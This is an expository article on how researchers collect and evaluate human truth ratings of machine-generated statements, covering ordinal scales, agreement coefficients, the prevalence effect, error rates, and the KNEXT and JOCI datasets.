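# Human ratings of whether machine-generated claims are true: scales, agreement and the label "never true"

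## What truth ratings, agreement scores and error rates measure

Human truth ratings are people's judgements, guided by written instructions, about whether statements are true or how plausible they seem. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, rely on them because programs extract or write far more statements than anyone can check. A research team pays a few people, called raters or annotators, to judge a sample of these statements, then reports the shares rated true and false. Other teams use those figures to compare systems, or use the rated statements to train and test new ones.

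The usefulness of a figure based on truth ratings depends on the question the raters answered, how the team merged their answers, and how often the raters were wrong. A team can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, raters may agree almost perfectly and still be wrong, or they may be right nearly every time they label a statement "false" but miss most of the false statements.

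### One statement, four questions

A program might produce the statement "a school bus is yellow" from the triple (school bus, HasProperty, yellow), a record made up of a head phrase, a relation and a tail phrase. A researcher can ask a rater at least four questions about the statement.

- Is it true? A rater in Ohio will probably say yes. A stricter rater says no, because some school buses are white, and so may a rater from a country where pupils ride in ordinary coaches.
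- How often is it true? "Mostly" is a reasonable answer for North America. The white buses that troubled the strict rater are no longer a difficulty, because the scale has room for exceptions.
- How likely is it? Some raters will estimate the chance that the next school bus they meet is yellow. Others will report how confident they feel. Someone who has never seen a school bus can still find a yellow one plausible.
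- Is it a good piece of general knowledge? Most people would say so. "A school bus weighs more than a teaspoon" is true of every school bus, and hardly anyone would think it worth recording.

Truth ratings depend on how the question is worded. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, collected ratings of 208 generics, sentences about a kind of thing without "all", "most" or "some". Their 84 participants rated truth from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" averaged 2.9 and "airplanes have passengers" 1.8. When the question was whether airplanes have these things because they are airplanes, the averages fell to 2.6 for wings and 0.6 for passengers. Participants also estimated how likely an airplane is to have a given feature. Hu and colleagues analysed these estimates separately because truth ratings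 do not simply follow from how common a feature is.

People even accept some generics that are false of most members of the kind. Participants in *Flexible Acceptance Condition of Generics from a Probabilistic Viewpoint* accepted all 30 statements whose feature strongly indicated the kind, including cases where only 23% of the kind had the feature. *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* found that people more readily endorse a generic about a feature with serious consequences, especially when the feature is rare. But how common the feature is still matters a great deal. In *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, participants saw tables of how many members of two invented alien groups had a feature, and the share of a group that had it was the main influence on whether a generic about that group seemed justifiable. So in a large set, "true" and "usually true" will tend to apply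 to the same statements, but a researcher cannot substitute one for the other when judging a single statement.

Some studies measure agreement without asking whether a statement is true. Whiting and Watts asked online workers whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most people would. Both questions measure opinion, so a false statement that many people believe would score high on both. Their data, which *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) reuses, cover 4,407 statements and 2,046 people.

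### Ordinal scales and "not sure"

The options never, sometimes, mostly and always form an ordinal scale, which means they have an order but the distances between them may not be equal. One exception is enough to move a statement from "never" to "sometimes", but the statement may have to be true in half of all cases to move from "sometimes" to "mostly".

Raters also need a way to say that they do not know. Without a "not sure" option, they often pick the middle of the scale, so a middle rating can mean either "true in some cases" or "no idea". If the form has the option, the team has to decide how to count those answers. Suppose four of ten raters answer "true", three "false" and three "not sure". Then 40% of the raters called the statement true, or 57% of those who gave a verdict, or 55% if the team counts each "not sure" as half a "true". All three are defensible, so readers need to know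 which one the team chose.

A cleaner design has raters record their confidence separately. Gavidia, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *CATs are Fuzzy PETs*, had graduate students label phrases as euphemisms or not, then rate their confidence in their interpretation from 1 to 3. Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado (2026), in *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods*, did something similar with language models, using "none" to mean that no category fitted the argument and a confidence score to record doubt. Truth ratings need the same separation, so that a rater's failure to find out whether a claim is true is not recorded as a judgement that it is false.

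### Combining several ratings

Most studies ask several raters about each statement and then keep a single label, the gold label, which can depend on how the answers are combined. Suppose five raters answer "always", "always", "mostly", "sometimes" and "never", and the options are coded from 3 (always) down to 0 (never). The mean is 1.8, slightly below "mostly", and the median, or middle answer, is "mostly". The most frequent answer is "always", although only two of the five raters chose it. If the team first merges "always" and "mostly" into "true", "true" wins by three votes to two.

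Taking a mean treats the code numbers as real distances. If four options from "never" to "always" are coded 0 to 3, three answers of "mostly" have a mean of 2, and so do two answers of "always" and one of "never". If the options are instead coded 0, 30, 80 and 100, which preserves their order equally well, the means are 80 and 67. The medians are "mostly" and "always" under both codings. The median is therefore the safer summary for an ordinal scale, though it doesn't show how far the dissenting answers are from the rest. In the second set, it would be "always" whatever the third answer was.

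The average of several annotators' ratings is more reliable than a single rating. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), where annotators graded on a scale from 0 to 4, Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement score with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.571 for one annotator's grade, while the reliability of the panel means was 0.802. The usual formula for the reliability of an average is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters. With r at 0.571, three raters are enough to reach 0.80. But averaging reduces only the errors that raters make independently. If they all hold the same misconception, adding more raters makes the result more consistent without correcting it.

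A team can also keep every label for each item instead of reducing them to one. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, points to work that does this because disagreement may reflect a real ambiguity in the item or a gap in the instructions. For "a school bus is yellow", a split between "always" and "mostly" is harmless, but one between "always" and "never" more likely means that the raters come from different countries or read the sentence differently. A median of "sometimes" would then match no rater's view.

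### Agreement coefficients

Raw agreement, Pₒ, is the proportion of statements to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to read but hard to compare across studies, because raters who guess also agree some of the time. Two raters who choose at random between "true" and "false" will agree on half of the statements on average, and with three labels they will agree on a third. Chance agreement rises when one label is much more common than the others. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which 95% of items fall under one label. Two raters who assign labels at random in that proportion will agree on 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

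Cohen's kappa, for two raters, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), with Pₑ = Σₖ p₁(k) · p₂(k)

Here p₁(k) and p₂(k) are the shares of statements to which the two raters gave label k. The numerator is the raters' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement beyond chance they could have reached. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance.

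Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, whether it lies between "mostly" and "always" or between "never" and "always". Quadratically weighted kappa counts each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale:

κ(w) = 1 − Σ w(i,j) · O(i,j) / Σ w(i,j) · E(i,j), with w(i,j) = (i − j)² / (m − 1)²

O(i,j) is the share of statements that rater 1 put at option i and rater 2 at option j, E(i,j) is the share expected by chance, p₁(i) · p₂(j), and m is the number of options. With four options, a gap of one step has a weight of 1/9, a gap of two steps 4/9 and a gap of three steps 1. Suppose two raters use each of four options equally often and agree on 80 statements out of 100. Unweighted kappa is 0.73 however far apart the ratings are on the other 20. Weighted kappa is 0.92 if all 20 are one step apart, and 0.28 if one rater chose "never" and the other "always" for all 20. However, the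 squared weights assume that the steps between options are equal, which the scale doesn't guarantee.

Fleiss's kappa handles more than two raters. For a statement with n ratings, of which n(k) carry label k, agreement is the share of pairs of raters who match:

P = Σₖ n(k) · (n(k) − 1) / (n · (n − 1))

When two raters out of three call a statement true, one of the three pairs of raters matches, so P is 0.33. Pₒ is the average of P over all statements, and Pₑ is Σₖ p(k)², where p(k) is the share of all ratings that carry label k. Both values then go into the kappa formula. Although this coefficient is also called kappa, it does not reduce to Cohen's kappa for two raters, because it computes chance agreement from everyone's pooled ratings, while Cohen's uses each rater's own label frequencies.

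Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between two ratings of the same statement, and Dₑ is the average distance between any two ratings in the whole collection, whichever statements they belong to. Written out for N statements with n ratings each, where n(i,j) counts the ratings of statement i at option j, m(j) counts all ratings at option j, and d(j,k) is the distance between two options:

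Dₒ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ n(i,j) · n(i,k) · d(j,k) / (N · n · (n − 1))

Dₑ = Σⱼ Σₖ m(j) · m(k) · d(j,k) / (N · n · (N · n − 1))

The researcher chooses the distance function used to calculate alpha. The distance can be 0 for a match and 1 for any mismatch, the squared difference between numbers, or a measure made for ordered labels. Artstein and Poesio warn that different distance functions produce different alphas from the same ratings, so an alpha is hard to interpret if its distance function isn't reported. Alpha can also be calculated when ratings are missing, which is useful when each rater sees only part of the material.

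Artstein and Poesio show that alpha pools the ratings, as Fleiss's coefficient does. It can therefore differ slightly from Cohen's kappa, although James equates the two when there are two raters, unordered labels and no missing data. In one of Artstein and Poesio's examples, two raters label 100 items, agree on 70 and use the labels at different rates. Cohen's kappa is 0.348, the pooled version is 0.341 and alpha is 0.344. Differences this small rarely matter, and the number of statements under each label matters far more.

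### The prevalence effect

Two raters judge 100 statements, nearly all of which look true to both of them.

| Lopsided set | Rater B: true | Rater B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: true | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Rater A: false | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They then judge another 100, of which about half look false.

| Even set | Rater B: true | Rater B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
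| Rater A: true | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| Rater A: false | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 92% in both sets. For the lopsided set, chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. For the even set, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.84.

It is tempting to call the 0.29 an artefact, and the literature often speaks of a "kappa paradox". But look at the label "false" on its own. In the lopsided set rater A marks six statements false, and rater B agrees on two of them, or 33%. In the even set the figure is 46 out of 50, or 92%. Artstein and Poesio show that the link is exact when both raters use the rare label equally often. With δ for the share of items that both raters put under the rare label, and ε for half the share on which they disagree,

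κ = δ / (δ + ε) − ε / (1 − (δ + ε))

which for the lopsided set is 0.02/0.06 − 0.04/0.94, or 0.33 − 0.04. When a label is rare, kappa comes close to the agreement on that label. Artstein and Poesio therefore defend the low value: reliability means being able to tell categories apart, and raters can reach 92% agreement by calling almost everything true. Anyone who plans to use the statements marked "false" should care about the 33%.

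Annotators rating machine-written claims can also agree often and still have a low kappa. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) had two annotators per field judge a total of 958 claims that language models had made about scientific topics. The annotators agreed 72% of the time on whether the evidence supported a claim, with a kappa of 0.30. In arts and humanities they agreed 73% of the time, with a kappa of 0.06. Abu Ahmad and colleagues report both numbers because, they argue, kappa underestimates agreement when one label dominates. But the arts and humanities figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement. Raw agreement doesn't show that the annotators did barely better than chance.

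Raters can agree closely and still have a low agreement coefficient. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), annotators scored the coherence of written justifications from 0 to 10. Alpha was −0.043, yet 92% of score pairs were within one point. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a quadratically weighted kappa of −0.11 for one quality of its summaries, although the two ratings matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than a point. When every item gets nearly the same score, raters agree on the general level, but their ratings contain almost no information about which items are better or worse.

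The simplest remedy is to report agreement separately for each label. *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays* reports agreement of 0.97 on the absence of a finding and 0.25 on its presence. A single overall percentage would have been high and misled readers about how well clinicians detect findings.

### AC1 and the verbal bands

Gwet's AC1 is a popular answer to the prevalence effect. It keeps the form of kappa and changes the chance term:

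Pₑ = Σₖ p(k) · (1 − p(k)) / (K − 1)

where K is the number of labels and p(k) the share of all ratings that carry label k. With two labels this term never exceeds 0.5, and it shrinks as one label takes over, whereas the chance term in kappa grows. AC1 is 0.91 for the lopsided set and 0.84 for the even one, which reverses the order that kappa gives. A weighted version, AC2, does the same job for ordered labels.

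Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 in general. Their three evaluators sorted 57 clinical trials by whether they randomized individuals or communities. All three gave the same answer for 84% of the trials, with a kappa of 0.04 and an AC1 of 0.88. However, one evaluator chose "community" four times, another six times and the third never. The AC1 fairly describes how often the evaluators matched, but it is not evidence that they could recognise a community trial.

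Statisticians have not settled the dispute. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes Gwet's objection that kappa computes chance agreement as if raters had assigned every label at random, and the reply from Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the subjects are nearly all alike. For a study of false statements among mostly true ones, kappa is the more useful warning, and raw agreement and AC1 can be reported alongside it.

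Labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" add little to these agreement scores. They come from Landis and Koch, who called values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the cut-offs were arbitrary. Content analysts are stricter. They look for at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8. Artstein and Poesio describe the choice of an adequate level as "little more than a black art". Gavidia and colleagues called their alpha of 0.415 "fair", but it is just inside "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale and too low even for tentative conclusions by the content-analysis convention.

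The label can also change with the coefficient. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.63 ("substantial") and an AC1 of 0.885 ("almost perfect") on the same decisions. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the same bands to both coefficients, because their values are not comparable.

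### True-negative rate and negative predictive value

All of these coefficients compare raters with one another rather than with the truth, so agreement among raters does not show that they are right. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both wrong about what happened. Similarly, many people believe that the colour red enrages bulls, which in fact react to the movement of the cape. Two raters who shared a hundred such misconceptions would agree that all hundred were true.

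To measure error, a researcher has to compare each label with whether the statement is actually true. Suppose one rater labels 1,000 statements, of which 950 are true and 50 are false.

| | Rater marks it true | Rater marks it false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement is true | 855 (true positives) | 95 (false negatives) | 950 |
| Statement is false | 10 (false positives) | 40 (true negatives) | 50 |
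| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

The true-negative rate, or specificity, is the share of false statements that the rater marks false:

true negatives / (true negatives + false positives) = 40/50 = 80%

The negative predictive value is the share of statements marked false that are in fact false:

true negatives / (true negatives + false negatives) = 40/135 = 30%

The rater labels 80% of false statements and 10% of true statements "false". With 950 true statements and 50 false ones, this produces 40 correct "false" labels and 95 wrong ones, so about 70% of the "false" labels are wrong. With 950 false statements and 50 true ones, the same rater would produce 760 correct "false" labels and 5 wrong ones. The negative predictive value would rise from about 30% to 99%, while the true-negative rate would stay at 80%.

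The negative predictive value can also be higher than the true-negative rate. A cautious rater who marks only ten of the 50 falsehoods false, and marks no true statement false, has a negative predictive value of 100% and a true-negative rate of 20%. Checking only those ten labels would not reveal the 40 missed falsehoods, which the rater marked true.

How often a medical test's result is correct also depends on how common the illness is. *How to Ease the Pain*, a guide to bringing diagnostic tests to market, describes a test that is positive for 90% of ill people and negative for 80% of healthy people. A negative result is correct 89% of the time if half of the population is ill, and 99% of the time if 5% is. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, as stable for practical purposes, but notes that study design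 and population can change it.

How a study collects its cases determines whether it can compute a true-negative rate or a negative predictive value. Remein and Wilkerson tried a blood-sugar test on 510 apparently healthy people and 70 diabetics, and 461 of the healthy people tested negative, a specificity (true-negative rate) of 90%. Of all 475 negative results, 97% came from healthy people, but the 97% means little because the researchers chose how many people to test from each group. *Biostatistics*, which reprints the counts, therefore allows percentages only within each group. Similarly, a team can compute a true-negative rate by collecting statements it knows to be false and asking raters about them, or a negative predictive value by collecting statements its raters marked false and checking them against the facts.

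A team that only collects ratings of machine-generated statements can compute neither. It has only the totals in the bottom row of the table, 865 marked true and 135 marked false, and can't split them by whether the statements were actually true. The 13.5% it can report is a share of all the statements, not a true-negative rate, and the same applies to any percentage of statements that raters call "never true". If the team has measured its raters' error rates on statements of known truth, it can correct the figure for those errors.

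Measuring the true-negative rate requires known negatives, which are statements that someone has shown to be false without relying on the ratings under test. *Medical Diagnostic Tests* calls a gold standard mandatory for judging a test's accuracy, and Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, argues that specificity should usually describe a test only relative to a reference standard. A "gold label" that is the median of the raters' own answers cannot serve as the gold standard for those raters, because it depends on the ratings under test.

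Abu Ahmad and colleagues built a program that decides whether a citation written by a language model refers to a real publication, and had a person look up 115 such citations by hand. The program rejected 73 of the 81 that did not exist, a true-negative rate of 90%. Of its 76 rejections, 73 were correct, a negative predictive value of 96%. Whether a publication exists is unusually easy to look up, but to check "a school bus is yellow", someone would first have to decide which country the claim covers and how many white buses would make it false.

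The known negatives also have to resemble the machine's errors. Raters will almost always reject "a school bus is a fruit", so a true-negative rate based on statements like that can't be used to estimate how well they judge "a school bus has seat belts", which is true in some places and false in others.

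## Statements extracted from text and rated from "I agree" to "I disagree" (KNEXT, 2010)

KNEXT is a program from the University of Rochester that turns ordinary text into simple general statements such as "a philosopher may have a conviction". Its developers wanted to give computers the everyday knowledge that people rarely write down because everyone already has it. By 2010 the program had produced millions of statements of very uneven quality, and the developers paid people online to rate a sample of them.

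### From a sentence to a "may" statement

Schubert (2002), in *Can We Derive General World Knowledge from Texts?*, started from the observation that a sentence about one event implies much about what is possible in general. For example, "He entered the house through its open door" implies that a person can enter a house, that houses have doors and that doors can be open.

To extract such implications, KNEXT first runs a parser, which marks the grammatical structure of the sentence. About 80 rules then convert the phrases into logical formulas, starting with the smallest phrases. The program drops modifiers, so "a long, dark corridor" becomes "a corridor", and replaces names with types, so "Mrs. MacReady" becomes "a woman". It keeps the formulas that can stand alone as claims, filters out many empty or malformed ones, and puts the rest into rough English with "may" or "can". Van Durme and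 Schubert report in *Open Knowledge Extraction through Compositional Language Processing* (2008) that the program produced "cock fights can be legal" and "persons may eat chicken" from a sentence about why cock fights are still legal in six American states.

The words "may" and "can" make most of these statements hard to falsify. For example, KNEXT produced "A person may burn a sawmill", which is true if anyone has ever burned one. Van Durme and Schubert mention a stricter reading, on which "a quote can be from a book" means that some minimum share of quotes (10% in their example) come from books. The sawmill statement is plainly false on that reading, but raters saw only the English sentence, with no minimum share to apply.

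Schubert considered outright falsehoods very rare in KNEXT's output, but they did occur. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), found that KNEXT had extracted "the Earth may revolve around the Sun" 327 times and "the Sun may revolve around the Earth" 126 times.

### From six labels to one scale

The first formal evaluation did include a label for false statements. In *Extracting and Evaluating General World Knowledge from the Brown Corpus* (2003), Schubert and Tong had five judges, including themselves, label 250 statements as reasonable general claims, too specific or obscure, vacuous, false, incomplete, or hard to judge. The judges called between 49% and 64% of the statements reasonable. Of the 103 statements that one judge did not call reasonable, the judge marked only 7 false and most of the others incomplete or hard to judge.

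The judges often chose different labels for the same statement. On average, a single judge called 57% of the statements reasonable, but all five judges did so for only 28%. Kappa for pairs of judges averaged 0.31, though Schubert and Tong distrusted the measure because of the prevalence effect. Five years later, Van Durme, Schubert and two volunteers used a similar set of six labels, again with only fair to moderate agreement. Van Durme and Schubert then moved to a five-point scale that merged every kind of flaw into "a single, general notion of acceptability" and had no answer that meant "false". Judges agreed more easily on how good a statement was than on what was wrong with it.

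The judges were still mostly the people who had built the program, as was common in the field. In *Evaluation of Commonsense Knowledge with Mechanical Turk*, Gordon, Van Durme and Schubert (2010) objected that this was slow and could bias the results, and that people outside AI research should decide what counts as commonsense knowledge. They had $100 in credit for Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and wanted to see how many usable ratings it would buy.

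### What "I disagree" could mean

Raters said how far they agreed with a sentence describing a KNEXT statement as "reasonably clear", "entirely plausible" and generic, and as neither too specific nor too general or vague to be useful. The scale ran from 1 ("I agree") through 3 ("I'm not sure") to 5 ("I disagree").

A rater who follows these instructions answers "I agree" only if the statement meets every condition, so agreement does imply that the rater finds it plausible. For "I disagree", one failed condition is enough, and the answer doesn't record which one. The four bad examples that Gordon and colleagues showed to raters illustrate the difference:

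| Bad example | Fault, according to the instructions | Is the statement false? |
|---|---|---|
| A thing may seek a way | Too vague | It says too little to be false |
| A cocktail party can be at Scotch Plains Country Club | Too specific | Almost certainly not |
| A pig may fly | Not literally true | Yes, leaving aside pigs in cargo planes |
| A word may mean | Information is missing | It is not yet a claim |

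A rater who had learned the task well would answer "I disagree" to all four, although only one is false. The same problem appears in a companion paper. *Learning from the Web* (Gordon, Van Durme and Schubert, 2010) gives an example for each of the five points of the scale, chosen from statements that two of the authors had rated alike, and none is there because it is false. "A person may have a head" received a 1, and "a thing can be readable" received a 2 because it is true but doesn't specify what kind of thing. The example of a 5 is "a % may undergo a deflation", which the authors could not imagine using as knowledge.

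The best-rated example is too weak, since it treats having a head as optional. Gordon and Schubert (2010), in *Quantificational Sharpening of Commonsense Knowledge*, wrote rules to turn such statements into stronger ones, such as "all or most persons have a head". They judged 200 of the results themselves, asking first whether the statement was a reasonable general claim, even if too weak, and, if it was, whether words such as "most" were strong enough. The two judges' averages were 3.01 and 2.73 on the first question and 1.66 and 1.71 on the second. Using two questions separates weak claims from unreasonable ones, but it doesn't separate false claims from garbled ones, and Gordon and Schubert noticed that parsing errors had spoiled some of the statements.

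The compound question worked reasonably well for the developers' own purposes. Gordon and colleagues collected average ratings for almost 3,000 statements and planned to release those rated between 1 and 2 as probably good. They also traced statements back to the extraction rules that produced them, and the rules' average ratings ranged from 1.6 to 4.8. A rule that keeps producing bad statements needs repair whether those statements are false or meaningless. But because statements rated near 5 can be meaningless rather than false, nobody could use them to calculate a true-negative rate.

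### The rounds on Mechanical Turk

Gordon and colleagues took random statements that KNEXT had extracted from the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection of British texts, and removed the most obviously malformed ones. Raters judged the rest in sets of 20. The measure of agreement was the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one rater's scores tend to rise as the other's fall.

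| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Round 1: raters in India with one another | 0.065 |
| Round 1: raters in India with raters in the US and Australia | 0.132 |
| Round 1: raters outside India with one another | 0.508 |
| Round 3: US raters with one another, original question | 0.34 |
| Round 3: US raters with one of the authors | 0.507 |
| Round 4: US raters with one another, new question and layout | 0.47 |

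For comparison, Gordon and colleagues' own ratings had previously correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. The low figures for raters in India could reflect their command of English or their attention to the task, though they had not rushed. Their median time for 20 statements was 201.5 seconds, against 115.5 for the others. Gordon and colleagues restricted later rounds to the United States. They abandoned round 2 when few people took up the work, and raised the pay from five to seven cents per set.

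In round 3, a few raters' scores had strongly negative correlations with the rest, as if they were using the scale backwards. One commented that she could not tell whether the sentence she was supposed to agree with was positive or negative. For round 4, the team asked a simpler question, "Do you agree this is a good statement of general knowledge?" They also put "I disagree" first, coloured the answers red and green, and told raters to reread the examples halfway through.

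The correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.47, but the team made all these changes together, so the rise can't be credited to the wording alone. It is also smaller than the difference between the non-Indian raters in round 1 and the US raters in round 3, two groups that answered the same question. The round 1 figure comes from only 40 completed sets, so some of that difference may be chance, and so may some of the improvement in round 4.

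The correlation of 0.507 with an author, who rated 100 of the round 3 statements, is higher than the raters' correlation with one another. One would expect this if individual raters were erratic but aimed at roughly the same standard as the author, who applied it more consistently. That standard was the whole list of conditions in the question, so the figure supports using crowd ratings to measure the quality of KNEXT's output, but it provides little evidence about whether raters can recognise a false statement.

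The team also chose the best and worst statement in each of ten sets and rated them 1 and 5. Of the 100 ratings these statements received, 65 matched the team's exactly and 77 were within one point. A rater who clicked "I agree" every time would have matched half of them, so 65 is a modest result for the clearest cases in each set.

Raters mostly chose "I agree" or "I disagree". They rarely chose "I'm not sure", which Gordon and colleagues thought might sound like waffling. Because "I'm not sure" was coded as 3, the midpoint, an average near 3 can come from doubt or from a split between raters. The mean in round 3 was 2.80, even though few raters chose "I'm not sure".

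In round 5, raters could mark a statement "incoherent" before grading it from "bad" to "good", and they did so 14% of the time. The share of "bad" ratings fell accordingly, while the middle of the scale barely changed. Some of the "I disagree" answers to the original question had therefore probably come from people who could not make sense of the statement. Later datasets gave malformed statements a separate label.

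### What correlation leaves out

The Pearson correlation between two raters' scores x and y is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the two raters' averages. The formula subtracts each rater's own average from every score, so a constant difference in leniency disappears. Suppose one rater gives five statements 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, and another gives them 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5. The correlation is a perfect 1, although they never choose the same answer. The first rater rejects nothing and the second accepts nothing. Krippendorff's alpha with squared distances is 0 for the same ratings.

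The developers themselves also differed in this way. Van Durme and Schubert each judged 80 statements of the form "an X may be Y", half of them about properties that KNEXT had extracted only once. On that half, one judge averaged 3.20, on the disagreeing side of the midpoint, and the other averaged 2.35, on the agreeing side. On the other half, the averages were 2.85 and 2.13. The reported correlation of 0.59 does not reflect that one judge was stricter on both halves, by more than 0.7 points on average.

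A constant difference between judges does not matter if a team only wants to know which extraction rules produce better statements, because both judges rank the rules in the same order. But the share of statements marked "I disagree" depends on how strict the raters are, so a high correlation between them cannot support a claim such as "30% of the output is bad", let alone "30% is false".

Correlation also depends on the mix of statements, because judges easily agree on obvious nonsense. In *Learning from the Web*, the two judges' ratings correlated at 0.78 for all 200 statements and at 0.73 for the 141 that passed an automatic filter against malformed output. This small drop suggests that some of the agreement came from recognising nonsense, which requires no knowledge of the world.

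### Filtering raters by their agreement with others

Five people rated each set in the main rounds. To find careless raters, Gordon and colleagues averaged each person's three highest correlations with the other raters of that set. They rejected work if this average was low enough to suggest random answers. They treated averages above 0.3 as a sign of more trustworthy ratings, and chose that cut-off by inspecting the responses.

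Removing the raters who agree least with the rest is a sensible way to catch people who click at random or read the scale backwards. But it raises the average correlation among those who remain even if everyone was guessing, so higher agreement is poor evidence that the filter worked. A fair test needs a comparison that played no part in the selection, such as the author's ratings or the preselected best and worst statements. The gain was small on both. The correlation with the author rose from 0.507 to 0.532, exact matches from 65% to 68%, and matches within one point from 77% to 82%.

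Filtering raters by agreement can also remove ratings that would be worth keeping in a study of truth. A rater who considered only whether each statement is true, ignoring usefulness and clarity, would agree with the statement about a cocktail party at Scotch Plains and with most other "may" statements. Those ratings would correlate poorly with the ratings of people who followed the instructions, so the rater could fall below the cut-off.

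As an example of a wrong answer, Gordon and colleagues cite a rater in Madras, removed by the filter, who agreed that "a person may look at some thing-referred-to of press releases". The sentence is clumsy and of no use as knowledge, but people do look at press releases, so the rater may simply have been judging whether the statement was true. An American rater agreed that "tes may have 1991es" and disagreed that "a trip can be to a supermarket", answers that are hard to explain except by carelessness.

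## Five degrees of likelihood, from "very likely" to "impossible" (JOCI, 2017)

Raters of KNEXT's output had to judge several qualities in one answer, and statements such as "a person may burn a sawmill" were so weak that almost nothing could make them false. Benjamin Van Durme, one of KNEXT's developers, later helped build a dataset with a narrower question, described in *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (Zhang, Rudinger and colleagues, 2017). Raters read a sentence that set a scene and judged only how likely a statement was in that scene. For example, they might read "John was excited to go to the fair" and judge how likely it was that the fair opens.

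The scene-setting sentence is called the context, and the statement is called the hypothesis. The JHU Ordinal Common-sense Inference corpus (JOCI), named after Johns Hopkins University, contains about 39,000 context-hypothesis pairs. Roughly four fifths of the contexts are photo captions from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Most of the others are the first sentences of short everyday stories from the ROCStories collection. The remaining thousand pairs come from the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), a test in which a program picks the more plausible of two outcomes.

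### Judging hypotheses instead of writing them

Zhang and colleagues used text to generate candidate hypotheses and asked people to judge how likely they were, rather than paying people to write them, as the makers of SNLI did. They chose this method because people can judge many statements that they would never think of writing. When psychologists asked people to list the features of things, nobody wrote "is larger than a tulip", although anyone can confirm that a dog is larger than a pencil. Text alone has a similar drawback, since writers rarely mention that a person walking into a room is breathing.

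Their main method descends from KNEXT. A program again reduces text, this time from a large news archive, to simple general propositions. It then links the nouns to their senses in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy, and turns the propositions into templates such as "person borrow ___ from library". As properties of each sense, the program selects the templates that distinguish it from its neighbours (people subscribe to magazines but borrow books from libraries), the most frequent templates, and the category above the sense in WordNet (a book is a publication). Finally, it picks a noun from the context and puts it into the selected templates.

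The program doesn't work out which sense of the noun the context uses, so a hypothesis may fit a different meaning. Some hypotheses are barely English, such as "The goal is a content".

A second method produced 1,211 of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network on SNLI pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, then gave it either a whole caption or a single word. The network generated "a person is cleaning" from "dustpan" alone.

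Later evidence gives some support to JOCI's decision to have people judge hypotheses rather than write them. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier that saw the hypotheses without their contexts. Such a classifier can still guess the label if people use telltale words when they write false sentences. It was right 69% of the time on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 34%. On JOCI's generated hypotheses the figures were 63% and 57%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they merged JOCI's three middle labels into one, and always choosing a large middle category is hard to beat. A classifier can also legitimately succeed without the context when a hypothesis is true in nearly any scene, as with JOCI's "The flooring is a horizontal surface".

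### Where the five labels came from

The linguist Laurence Horn arranged words for certainty on two scales, one running from "certain" through "likely" to "possible" and the other from "impossible" through "unlikely" to "uncertain". Each word implies the weaker ones after it, so whatever is certain is also likely and possible. Zhang and colleagues took the first scale, replaced "certain" with "very likely", and added "impossible" from the second because it means "not possible". They then split "possible" into "plausible" and "technically possible", which gave five labels coded from 5 down to 1.

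| Context | Hypothesis | Three ratings | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| John was excited to go to the fair | The fair opens | 5, 5, 5 | Very likely |
| Today my water heater broke | A person looks for a heater | 4, 4, 3 | Likely |
| John's goal was to learn how to draw well | A person accomplishes the goal | 3, 3, 4 | Plausible |
| Kelly was playing a soccer match for her university | The university is dismantled | 2, 2, 2 | Technically possible |
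| A woman wearing denim is surrounded by pigeons | People are made of the denim | 1, 1, 1 | Impossible |

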